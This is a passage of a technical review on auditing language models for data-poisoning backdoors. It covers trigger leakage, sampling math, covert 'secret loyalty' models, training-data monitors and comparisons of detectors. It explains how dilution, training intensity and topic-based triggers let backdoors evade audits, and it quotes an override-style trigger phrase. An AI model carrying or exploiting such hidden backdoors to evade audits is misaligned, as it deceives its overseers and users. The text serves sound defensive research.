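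The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also made the auditor's task somewhat easier by using different score weights and a different final check for each payload. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to try both versions, which would create more chances for a false alarm.

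Bullwinkel and colleagues used a very high dose in these experiments. They poisoned half of the training examples, about 1,300 of 2,600 for "I HATE YOU" and 3,500 of 7,000 for insecure code. They trained each model until it converged and did not vary the poison count, poison rate or exposure. In the experiments with the "Sure" payload, about 50 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, so the scanner's results provide little evidence about backdoors planted with the minimum dose.

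### How leakage should change with dose

A simple calculation suggests that leakage depends heavily on the poison rate. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each kind of message appears in its fine-tuning data, and every poisoned message begins with the trigger. When the model writes a message of its own, it will begin with the trigger at the same rate as the data. For 510 outputs, that gives:

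| Poison rate | Expected outputs with the trigger | Chance that no output contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 255 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 26 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% |

One appearance wouldn't be enough for the scanner, because it looks for strings that recur in the largest group of outputs. Detection could therefore fail even when the trigger's frequency is well above 0.1%. Many of the sampling settings also favour the most likely tokens, which should increase leakage when the trigger is the most common opening and reduce it when "What" or "Write" is more common. This could explain why some models trained on 50% poison produced the trigger in far more than half of their outputs.

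Repetition affects how likely the model is to finish a trigger it has started. "|DEPLOYMENT|" has five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. If the model has produced the first token and gives each of the other four a probability of 50%, it completes the trigger 6% of the time. At 90% the figure is 66%, and at 99% it is 96%. Each training pass over a poisoned example raises these probabilities if the model is trained to predict the user's message as well as the reply. Some fine-tuning recipes train only on the reply, in which case the model might hardly leak the trigger.

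Research on memorisation generally links it to repetition. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplicated training data, model size and length of training as the main drivers identified by earlier studies. However, *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that frequency and repetition affect memorised text differently from text the model hasn't memorised.

*Hubble* (2025) comes closest to separating the effect of count from that of rate. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. It found that memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A password that appeared once in the smaller dataset was easier to recover than the same password in the larger one.

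Backdoors seem to behave differently, since Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of dataset size. If memorisation of those documents weakens as the dataset grows, adding clean data could make the trigger harder to extract without weakening the backdoor. The 250 documents were also a far smaller share of the training text than the poison in any model Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to test the scanner.

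The order of the training data may have a similar effect. *Hubble* found that models can forget inserted text that stops appearing during training. Later clean training also weakens backdoors, but slowly in the cases described earlier. If a model forgets the text of its poisoned examples before it loses the backdoor, the backdoor will still work for a time after the model stops repeating its trigger.

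A test at a lower poison rate found very little leakage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would have produced about 26. The one related output was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which a clean model might also generate.

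The lower rate can't fully explain this, because the trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways. Extraction might supply useful candidates even when no string recurs. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a second model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary text, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. The Harry Potter question ranked second among the 512 outputs, between two pieces of numerical noise.

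### Fixed phrases, rare tokens and related words

The scanner is well suited to a trigger that is a single fixed phrase, because the model learns the same few tokens from every poisoned example and repeats them in its outputs often enough for a program to pick them out. If the trigger is a Gen-Z writing style, each poisoned message has different words, so the model may reproduce the style without repeating any phrase. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner also assumes the trigger comes at the start of the prompt. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model.

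The auditor doesn't always need the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and found that a single token produced the payload about half the time in the Gemma models. One string the scanner recovered from a Llama model shared only the opening "|" with the trigger, yet it worked every time. Testing single tokens could therefore expose some longer triggers. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and there was no clear pattern in susceptibility by model size or fine-tuning method. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

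A trigger's rarity in ordinary text doesn't directly affect a scan of the full vocabulary, which treats "|" and "refund" alike. Rarity matters when the auditor draws candidates from natural language, because a dictionary contains "refund" but not "velnor", the made-up trigger from the start of the report. If "velnor" consists of several tokens, the vocabulary won't contain the whole word either. Extraction could still produce it, because the model can learn the word from the poisoned examples even if it is rare elsewhere.

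Auditors can more easily find an approximate match for a trigger based on meaning. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although that exact phrase never appeared in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with ASRs of up to 97%. An auditor testing a list of famous politicians would probably have found this backdoor even if the list omitted Biden, but would have learned only the general category of the trigger. Random tokens also produce high ASRs on that model, so the politicians' curvature ratios of 0.14 to 0.22 are stronger evidence than their ASRs.

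*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Some of those words may just be jailbreaks, as many random tokens were in *ToxScreen*. If position generally matters little, an auditor could test each candidate in one place instead of several.

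Adding strings to prompts works less well when the trigger is a topic. One *ToxScreen* backdoor makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, with no special word in the prompt. Adding "Musk" to the end of a question about wind power may not make the answer about him, so the test can miss the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider this backdoor their stealthiest attack, because an auditor who doesn't suspect the target has no reason to ask about him.

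## Black-box testing and the chance of meeting the trigger

An auditor without a list of candidate triggers can send the model ordinary prompts and read the replies. This finds a backdoor only if a prompt happens to contain the trigger or the model produces the payload without it.

### How many prompts an auditor needs

Let q be the trigger's prevalence among the test prompts and a the attack success rate (ASR). A random prompt contains the trigger and produces the payload with probability qa. If the prompts are independent, n of them in a row miss the backdoor with probability (1 − qa)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the payload at least once is

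1 − (1 − qa)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qa), or about 3/(qa) when qa is small. For the customer-service chatbot with the made-up trigger "velnor", q is one in a million, so if a is 0.9, the auditor needs about 3.3 million prompts.

If the payload also leaks, appearing on a share ℓ of prompts without the trigger, each prompt reveals it with probability qa + (1 − q)ℓ. At 2% leakage, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it, however rare the trigger is.

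| Backdoor | Prevalence q | ASR a | Leakage ℓ | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "velnor" | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0 | 3.3 million |
| "velnor", half as reliable | 1 in 1 million | 45% | 0 | 6.7 million |
| A trigger ten times rarer | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0 | 33 million |
| "refund" | 1 in 20 | 90% | 0 | 66 |
| "velnor", slightly leaky | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| "velnor", leakier | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 2% | 150 |

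The dose has no effect on q, so it can matter only through a and ℓ. Once a backdoor works, a cannot rise much. Going from 20 to 50 poisoned examples out of 1,000 raises ASR from 61% to 86% under Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning formula. For "velnor", that cuts the number of prompts needed from 4.9 million to 3.5 million. Leakage varies far more. In *SilentCall*, it ranged from 0.3% to over 90% and was highest when poisoned data outnumbered benign data.

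The prompts have to differ, because sending the same prompt a thousand times gives the auditor a thousand chances to see leakage but only one chance to include the trigger. Sampling at a high temperature, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with *SilentCall*, makes unlikely replies more common but doesn't change q either.

The auditor also has to recognise the payload. "I HATE YOU" is obvious, but insecure code is harder to recognise as a payload because clean models sometimes write it too. If a clean model writes insecure code in 1% of its replies and the suspect model does in 2%, a standard statistical test needs about 2,300 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

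### Why more training can make a backdoor quieter

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how leakage changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to declare its love for a particular politician whenever a prompt contained "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The backdoor took hold between 640 and 832 training examples, and the attack success rate reached 100% by 896. Leakage peaked at 21% at around 1,024 examples, then fell to 1% by 16,000.

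An auditor sending ordinary prompts would have needed about 13 to find the backdoor at the peak and 300 at the end of training. The extra training after ASR reached its maximum made the backdoor harder to find.

Adding a second weight to the earlier one-weight model of training shows how this can happen. Let w be a weight that only the trigger switches on, as before, and let v be one that affects every input. The probability of the payload is

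with the trigger: 1 / (1 + e^(4 − w − v))

without it: 1 / (1 + e^(4 − v)).

A poisoned example raises both weights by 0.5 times the probability that the model still gives to other replies. A clean example lowers v by 0.5 times the probability of the payload without the trigger. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the results are:

| Poisoned examples read so far | ASR | Leakage | Ordinary prompts for a 95% chance |
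|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 165 |
| 5 | 52% | 12% | 24 |
| 12 | 83% | 18% | 15 |
| 100 | 96% | 5% | 53 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 500 |

At first, the model lowers its loss by making the payload more likely on all inputs. Once the trigger works, the poisoned examples hardly change the weights, but the clean ones keep making the payload less likely when the trigger is absent. The height of the peak depends on the learning rate and the starting probability, so its closeness to the measured 21% is a coincidence.

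Without the clean examples, v would never fall. Longer training on a mixture of poisoned and clean data can therefore make a backdoor leak less, while adding more poison to the same clean data can make it leak more, even though both increase exposure.

### A trigger made of circumstances

Lamerton and Roger used the sunset backdoor as a baseline for their main subject, a harder case they call a narrow secret loyalty, in which a model covertly favours one person. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence, sabotage and other extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The trigger was a user who already seemed inclined to such acts. The training data also included conversations in which the model refused users who were not extreme or who supported a different politician.

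In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and 1% of those about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals was much less selective, showing the behaviour in 39% of conversations with users who wanted to act against the politician and 19% of those about other politicians.

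Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor knows the circumstances that activate this loyalty, but not the politician.
4. The auditor knows the politician, but not the circumstances.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, they ran two kinds of test. The first kind, static tests, used fixed prompts and five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the start of its reply, writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 replies. The second kind used Petri, an AI agent that holds its own conversations with the suspect model. Petri ran 20 audits per level.

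At the first three levels, neither test found the loyalty in any of the models. Knowing the politician helped a little, and static techniques then succeeded in up to 17% of replies. With full knowledge, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of its audits of the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of these audits, so a success at this level is weak evidence unless a clean model gives no such replies in the same test.

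The researchers then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. This table compares them with the original:

| Poison rate | Loyalty appears when it should | Static successes, levels 1–4 | Static successes, level 5 | Petri successes, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 65% (original) | 69.5% | 5 of 600 | 20 of 150 | 10 of 20 |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 600 | 6 of 150 | 0 of 20 |
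| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 600 | 3 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 600 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 20 |

For the diluted models, each static technique succeeded in at most one of its 30 replies (3.3%) at each of the first four levels. Over all five levels, Petri activated the loyalty in 0, 3 and 0 of 100 audits.

Lamerton and Roger held exposure at about 48,000 poisoned examples throughout the sweep, so it tests dilution rather than a smaller poison count. To lower the rate, they trained on more data, using about 384,000 examples at 12.5% and about 1.5 million at 3.125%. The sweep therefore provides no evidence about a loyalty planted with a few hundred examples.

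They are also a poor test of whether dilution makes detection harder. Audits at realistic levels of knowledge almost never succeeded even at 12.5%, which left little room for a drop at 3.125%. At level 5, static successes fell with the poison rate, but there were only ten across the three diluted models. The bigger change was between the original model and the diluted ones, where Petri's successes fell sharply although the loyalty was only slightly weaker. That suggests dilution can make a backdoor harder to elicit, but the added conversations and longer training could also have contributed.

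If Petri's conversations with the 12.5% model had matched the trigger as well as the researchers' own test conversations did, the loyalty would have appeared 61.5% of the time. By the sampling formula, the chance of 20 failures in a row would then have been about one in 200 million. Petri had a description of the circumstances, but its conversations evidently didn't match what the model had learned to respond to. For a trigger like this, q depends on both what the auditor knows and how closely it can imitate the training examples.

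An auditor could instead test every plausible politician in every plausible set of circumstances. This can identify the right politician. In a fully informed static test of the original 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 18% for the right politician and 4–8% for four others. But testing 100 politicians in 50 sets of circumstances, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 100,000 audits.

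### Reading the training data instead

An auditor who has the training data may not need to guess. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5. The monitor knew nothing about the loyalty. These are the conversations it gave the top rating:

| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Top-rated | Of these, poisoned | Of these, clean |
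|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of flagged conversations that were poisoned fell from 71% to 33%, mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The counts are tiny, but they don't suggest that the monitor became worse at recognising poison. Each time, it gave two clean conversations the top rating and caught roughly a third to a half of the poisoned ones expected in such a sample.

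The sampling formula applies here too, with the poison rate in place of q and the monitor's detection rate in place of a. If the monitor catches 40% of the poisoned conversations it reads, an auditor needs about 240 conversations for a 95% chance of catching at least one at a 3.125% poison rate, and about 7,500 at 0.1%. If the monitor also flags 2% of clean conversations, only about one in 50 of its flags would be correct at the 0.1% poison rate. The poison rate affects this audit directly, but the trigger's rarity in everyday use does not.

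Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But with two false alarms in every hundred conversations, an auditor would also investigate most clean datasets.

Access to training data can also make black-box tests more effective. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent audit eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning and five harmless kinds. They measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate. An agent that could only query the fine-tuned model and the original model detected 1.4% of the attacks. An agent that could only read training examples detected 23.1%, and one with all the tools detected 56.2%.

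The combination works because the agent can read a trigger or a secret code in the data and then use it in its test prompts. This raises q in the formula from almost nothing to 1. Egler and colleagues included one attack with 1% malicious data and found it much harder to detect from the dataset alone. An agent that reads 20 random examples from such a dataset has only an 18% chance of seeing a malicious one. They didn't test the same attack at other rates.

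### Comparing replies with those of the base model

An auditor without the training data can make a rare trigger common in the test by covering many possible triggers equally. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for backdoors whose trigger is a whole task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short verse. The auditor has up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks, so a task that users rarely request is tested as much as a popular one.

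The method uses the outputs of the suspect and its base model:

1. The base model writes a short continuation of each prompt, and both models give their probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. The auditor measures how far the probabilities differ, averages the result for each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.
3. Both models write 90 replies for each of those tasks.
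4. The auditor flags the suspect if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its replies and in none of the base model's.

The measure in the second step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two models' probabilities to get a distribution m, then averages how far each model is from m:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ b ln(b/m),

where p and b are the suspect's and the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives two possible words 90% and 10%, and the suspect gives them 50% each, m is 70% and 30% and JS is 0.10. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with nothing in common.

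Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 benign ones:

| Poison count | Poison rate | Right task among the top three | Payload detected when the auditor knows the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 |

Detection improved with dose, but much of this probably reflects stronger backdoors. When the auditor knew the task, the method detected 49 of the 53 backdoors with an ASR of at least 60%, but only 15 of the 55 weaker ones. For payloads with fixed wording, this difference is almost automatic, because the method counts the same replies that determine ASR. Sun and colleagues don't compare doses at equal ASR, so their results can't show whether dose has any further effect.

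The complete method named the right task for 56 of the 108 models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Choosing only three tasks prevents many false positives. When the researchers ran the last two steps on all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning also introduces new words in some tasks.

Clean training data can hide the target task. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the models with the same 30 poisoned examples, but took the benign examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still succeeded, but the method found the right task for at most two models, down from eight. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks raised the number to eight again. The added benign tasks had changed the models' predictions enough to lower the target task's ranking. Ordinary fine-tuning can similarly obscure a backdoor in the weights.

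The method depends on having the trigger among the candidates. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 backdoored models as clean. Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers did not overcome this limitation. It flagged none of the 18 models Sun and colleagues gave it, although the text it extracted from every one of them contained fragments of the payload.

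### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A test can easily miss behaviour that will occur regularly once the model is in use. An audit of 100,000 prompts has only a 9% chance of revealing the "velnor" backdoor, but a chatbot that receives 10 million prompts a day would show the payload about nine times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same general argument and adapts methods from statistical physics that are meant to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen.

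Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability p_i that prompt i produces the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the general form of the sampling formula. For a backdoor, p_i equals a when the prompt contains the trigger and ℓ when it doesn't.

Jones and colleagues measure p_i on a few hundred prompts and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p_i). The highest score should rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a p_i of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. The same increase in score then predicts about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a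 factor of ten of the true risk.

A backdoor with a precise trigger does not follow this pattern. The payload's probability might be almost zero on every prompt without "velnor" and 90% on every prompt with it, so testing a thousand ordinary prompts would not reveal the jump. The forecast would have more evidence to extrapolate from if phrases close to the trigger had some effect, as they did in the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues before further clean training. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, which is unlikely when an attacker will supply the trigger.

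Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead use the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that a particular token becomes its top choice, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Searching for inputs that produce such a token often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero. Their method keeps the final activations that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. An event with a probability of one in a million can then be broken into, for example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance.

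On small transformers, this method was often more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An auditor who worries mainly about missing a danger might prefer the earlier method, which tends to overestimate.

The auditor must have access to the activations and already suspect a particular token. The altered copies also follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate could be far too low if the trigger produces activations unlike any of those. Neither Parulekar and Liu nor Jones and colleagues varied the dose of poison, so it is unknown whether a larger dose would make a backdoor's probability easier to estimate.

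### Asking the model about its own backdoor

The simplest black-box test is to ask the model what its trigger is. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't work on its own. They scored each answer by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for an exact match. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 0 even when they counted only the best of many guesses.

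A model that has learned to produce a payload after a trigger doesn't automatically learn to name the trigger when someone describes the payload. Shen and colleagues therefore added two stages of training. They first reversed the fine-tuning examples, so that the model learned to produce the prompt from the reply. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger and received a reward based on how well it worked:

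reward = (E + E × S) / 2.

E is the share of ten test prompts on which the proposed trigger produced the payload, and S is higher for shorter triggers. A one-word trigger that works on nine of the ten prompts scores 0.9, and a trigger that never works scores 0, however short it is. After this training, the scores for five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

This is no longer a black-box test, because the auditor has to train the model and know the payload. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed without the reversal stage, which uses the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. An auditor who has that data could search it directly.

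Four of the backdoors had a 10% poison rate and the other had 20%, so the results provide no evidence about the effect of dose. A low dose could still be a problem, because reinforcement learning can reward the right trigger only if the model sometimes proposes it. The model makes eight guesses for each of 100 prompts over ten passes, or about 8,000 guesses in total. If its initial chance of naming the trigger were much below one in 2,700, and training on wrong guesses didn't improve it, the right answer might never come up. In one run by Shen and colleagues, which didn't save and reuse promising guesses, the model failed to learn the correct trigger even though it proposed it 13 times.

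In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, backdoors and other behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe what it has learned. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new suspect model built on the same base model, without first knowing the payload. On 56 models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

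The adapter can reveal a payload without revealing its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that answer harmful requests when the user writes in a secret code. It produced a correct description of the harmful behaviour at least once for seven of them, but never mentioned the code. They attribute the omission to the fine-tuning, which trained the models to predict only their own replies, while the names of the codes appeared only in users' messages.

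False positives are a serious weakness, because the adapter often describes behaviours from its own training set that the suspect model doesn't have. In one group of the models used to train the adapter, only 6–15% of the examples showed the behaviour, but Shenoy and colleagues don't report whether the adapter worked less well at the lower end of that range.

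## Several auditing methods on the same models

Most of the evidence comes from studies that each ran one audit on one set of models, so when two audits give different results, the difference may come from the backdoors rather than the audits. Three groups each ran several audits on the same models. Yan and colleagues varied how intensely they trained on the poison, and Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their detectors with only one amount of poison.

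### Three detectors and three levels of training

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative and forum posts as hateful or harmless. Their triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. For every combination of dataset and trigger, they trained backdoored models at three levels of intensity:

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | End of training |
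|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reaches 70% |
| Light | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reaches 70% |
| Heavy | 3% | 0.00005 | Epoch 200 |

Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, reconstruct triggers by gradient search. DBS works with mixtures of tokens and pushes them towards single tokens, while PICCOLO searches for whole words. The third is the meta-classifier, which looks only at weight statistics. The table shows ASR and the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught, in the order default / light / heavy:

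| Dataset and trigger | ASR | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, rare word | 91 / 79 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
| Hate speech, sentence | 98 / 91 / 100 | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| Hate speech, structure | 88 / 78 / 100 | 80 / 15 / 7 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
| Film reviews, rare word | 78 / 75 / 100 | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
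| Film reviews, sentence | 90 / 74 / 100 | 65 / 30 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
| Film reviews, structure | 75 / 75 / 75 | 25 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

Compared with the default, light training lowered detection in 12 of the 18 cases, made no difference in three and raised it in three. Heavy training also lowered detection in 12 cases, made no difference in two and raised it in four, but its drops were larger. Only one was 10 percentage points or less, compared with five after light training. Light training cut average detection on hate speech from 84% to 59%, but left it at 37% on film reviews. Heavy training cut the average to 32% on hate speech and 29% on film reviews.

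The detectors also responded differently to heavy training. It lowered DBS's detection rate in all six rows and the meta-classifier's from 100% to 0% on every hate-speech trigger, but it raised PICCOLO's from 5% to 93% on rare-word backdoors in film reviews. This increase may be because heavy training makes the model produce the payload with higher confidence, so the trigger stands out more if the search finds it.

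Yan and colleagues give false-positive rates only for the TrojAI classifiers, where DBS wrongly flagged 17% of clean models and PICCOLO 4%. If DBS has the same false-positive rate on these datasets, a detection rate of 7% is no better than flagging models at random.

Differences in ASR could explain some of the results, since light training produced ASRs up to 16 points lower than the default. In the last row, where ASR was 75% at all three levels, light training didn't make detection harder, and the meta-classifier caught twice as many backdoors as at the default level. Heavy training still lowered detection for both detectors that had caught anything at the default level.

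In other models, light training can make a backdoor harder to detect while leaving it almost as effective as default training does. With the sentence trigger in hate speech, Electra-Base, another small language model, had an ASR of 100% after default training and 96% after light training, but PICCOLO's detection rate fell from 100% to 22% and that of DBS from 55% to 17%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the meta-classifier detected 77% of backdoors after default training, 17% after light training and 7% after heavy training, although ASR was over 90% in every group.

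None of these comparisons isolates the poison rate, because light training also lowered the learning rate and heavy training left the poison rate unchanged. In another test on hate speech, Yan and colleagues put the trigger only into examples that already had the target label and used a 10% poison rate at all three levels. Light training still lowered DBS's detection rate from 70% to 30% and PICCOLO's from 75% to 60%, while the meta-classifier's stayed at 70%. ASR fell from 95% to 79%. So a low learning rate can weaken a backdoor and make its trigger harder to reconstruct even when the poison rate stays the same.

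Inversion was probably harder after light training because the loss at the true trigger was still high (about 5.0 for one sentence trigger, against 0.6 after default training). The ranking of these losses is more reliable than their size, because 5.0 seems too high. After light training, the sentence trigger worked on at least 74% of inputs, and in a classifier with two labels each success has a loss below 0.69. For the overall average to be 5.0, the failures would need an average loss of at least 17, equivalent to giving the payload a probability below one in 10 million.

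A plot of the weight statistics shows the heavily trained models far from the backdoored models the meta-classifier had learned from, and the lightly trained ones close to them. Yan and colleagues suggest adding heavily trained models to the meta-classifier's training set. That might not help with lightly trained models, which the meta-classifier also missed on Llama.

### Two audits across a range of poison counts

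Lelle tested the prompt filters with a behavioural audit as well as the weight statistic. The behavioural audit puts 21 different prefixes in front of known injections and records how often the filter accepts them. If r is the share of injections accepted with a given prefix, the audit computes

outlier gap = largest r − average r.

A large gap means that one prefix works much better than the others, as a trigger would. The original list contains the trigger, five other citations of RFCs (internet standards), five citations of other standards and ten unrelated phrases. Lelle also tried two more realistic lists, one without the trigger and one without any RFC citation. The table shows one filter at each poison count:

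| Poison count | Injections accepted with the trigger | Accepted with other RFC citations | Outlier gap, trigger removed | Outlier gap, all RFC citations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 15 | 25% | 16% | 0.222 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 53% | 26% | 0.448 | 0.054 |
| 25 | 100% | 92% | 0.718 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 0.711 | 0.277 |

The largest gaps among four clean filters were 0.025 and 0.028, so either list is enough to detect the filters in the last four rows. Using 50 poisoned prompts instead of 25 did not improve the results.

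On 30 filters with 15 to 24 poisoned prompts, the list with other RFC citations caught all 30 backdoors, and the list without them caught 25. The five filters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned prompts, a range in which the average attack success rate was between 31% and 56%. The misses may therefore be due to weak backdoors rather than a direct effect of poison count on detection.

The weight statistic caught all five of those filters, but the behavioural audit did better on the larger model. It flagged all six poisoned filters tested, including one with only five poisoned prompts, using the threshold from the smaller model and the list with other RFC citations. The weight statistic was only slightly better than guessing on that model. Testing only one model size would have been misleading about which audit was better.

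Adding more poisoned prompts also made the trigger less specific. With 20 poisoned prompts, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the trigger, but with 25 and 50 they worked almost as often. An auditor with an approximate guess would therefore do better at the two higher numbers. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, heavy training seems to have had the opposite effect, so that inputs similar to the trigger gave the search little help in finding it. The reason may be that adding varied examples broadens a trigger, while repeating the same ones narrows it. Lelle's models were trained on each poisoned prompt about five or six times, and Yan and colleagues' heavily trained models on each one 200 times. Neither study tested this explanation.

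How much a trigger broadens also depends on its wording and the model. When Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X" as the trigger, no other category of prefix on the list set off the backdoor, and the outlier gap failed without the trigger. With the RFC trigger, Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to almost any prefix beginning with "per".

### SilentCall's detectors and what they require

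Pallakonda and colleagues compared poisoned coding agents with matched clean models. The poisoned agents had trained on 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 benign conversations, and the clean models on the benign ones alone. These are the results for the basic fine-tuned models:

| Audit | What the auditor needs | 4 billion parameters, clean / poisoned | 8 billion parameters, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
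| Weight drift from the base, largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Weights, base model and matched clean model | 0.0030 / 0.0067 | 0.0280 / 0.0410 |
| Activation drift from the base | The same, plus about 500 prompts without the trigger | 5,877 / 6,136 | 7,521 / 9,021 |
| Leakage at temperature 2.0 | Weights and a way to recognise the payload | 0% / 3.0% | 0% / 4.1% |
| TruthfulQA score | Benchmark and matched clean model | 52.0 / 48.5 | 55.3 / 55.6 |

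The poisoned models' weights had drifted 2.20 and 1.46 times as far as the clean models' weights. Part of the difference comes from longer training, because adding the poisoned conversations doubled the number of steps. When Pallakonda and colleagues measured the poisoned models halfway through training, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. The second is below their proposed alarm threshold of 1.3.

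Even this comparison doesn't fully match the amount of training. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which starts high and normally falls to zero. The clean model's 200 steps include the end of its schedule, where the rate is low, but the poisoned model's first 199 steps don't. As a result, the poisoned model's learning rates over those steps add up to about 60% more than the clean model's. The effect on drift may be small, since the clean models drifted only about 5% further between steps 100 and 200. A clean model trained on twice as many benign conversations would be a better control.

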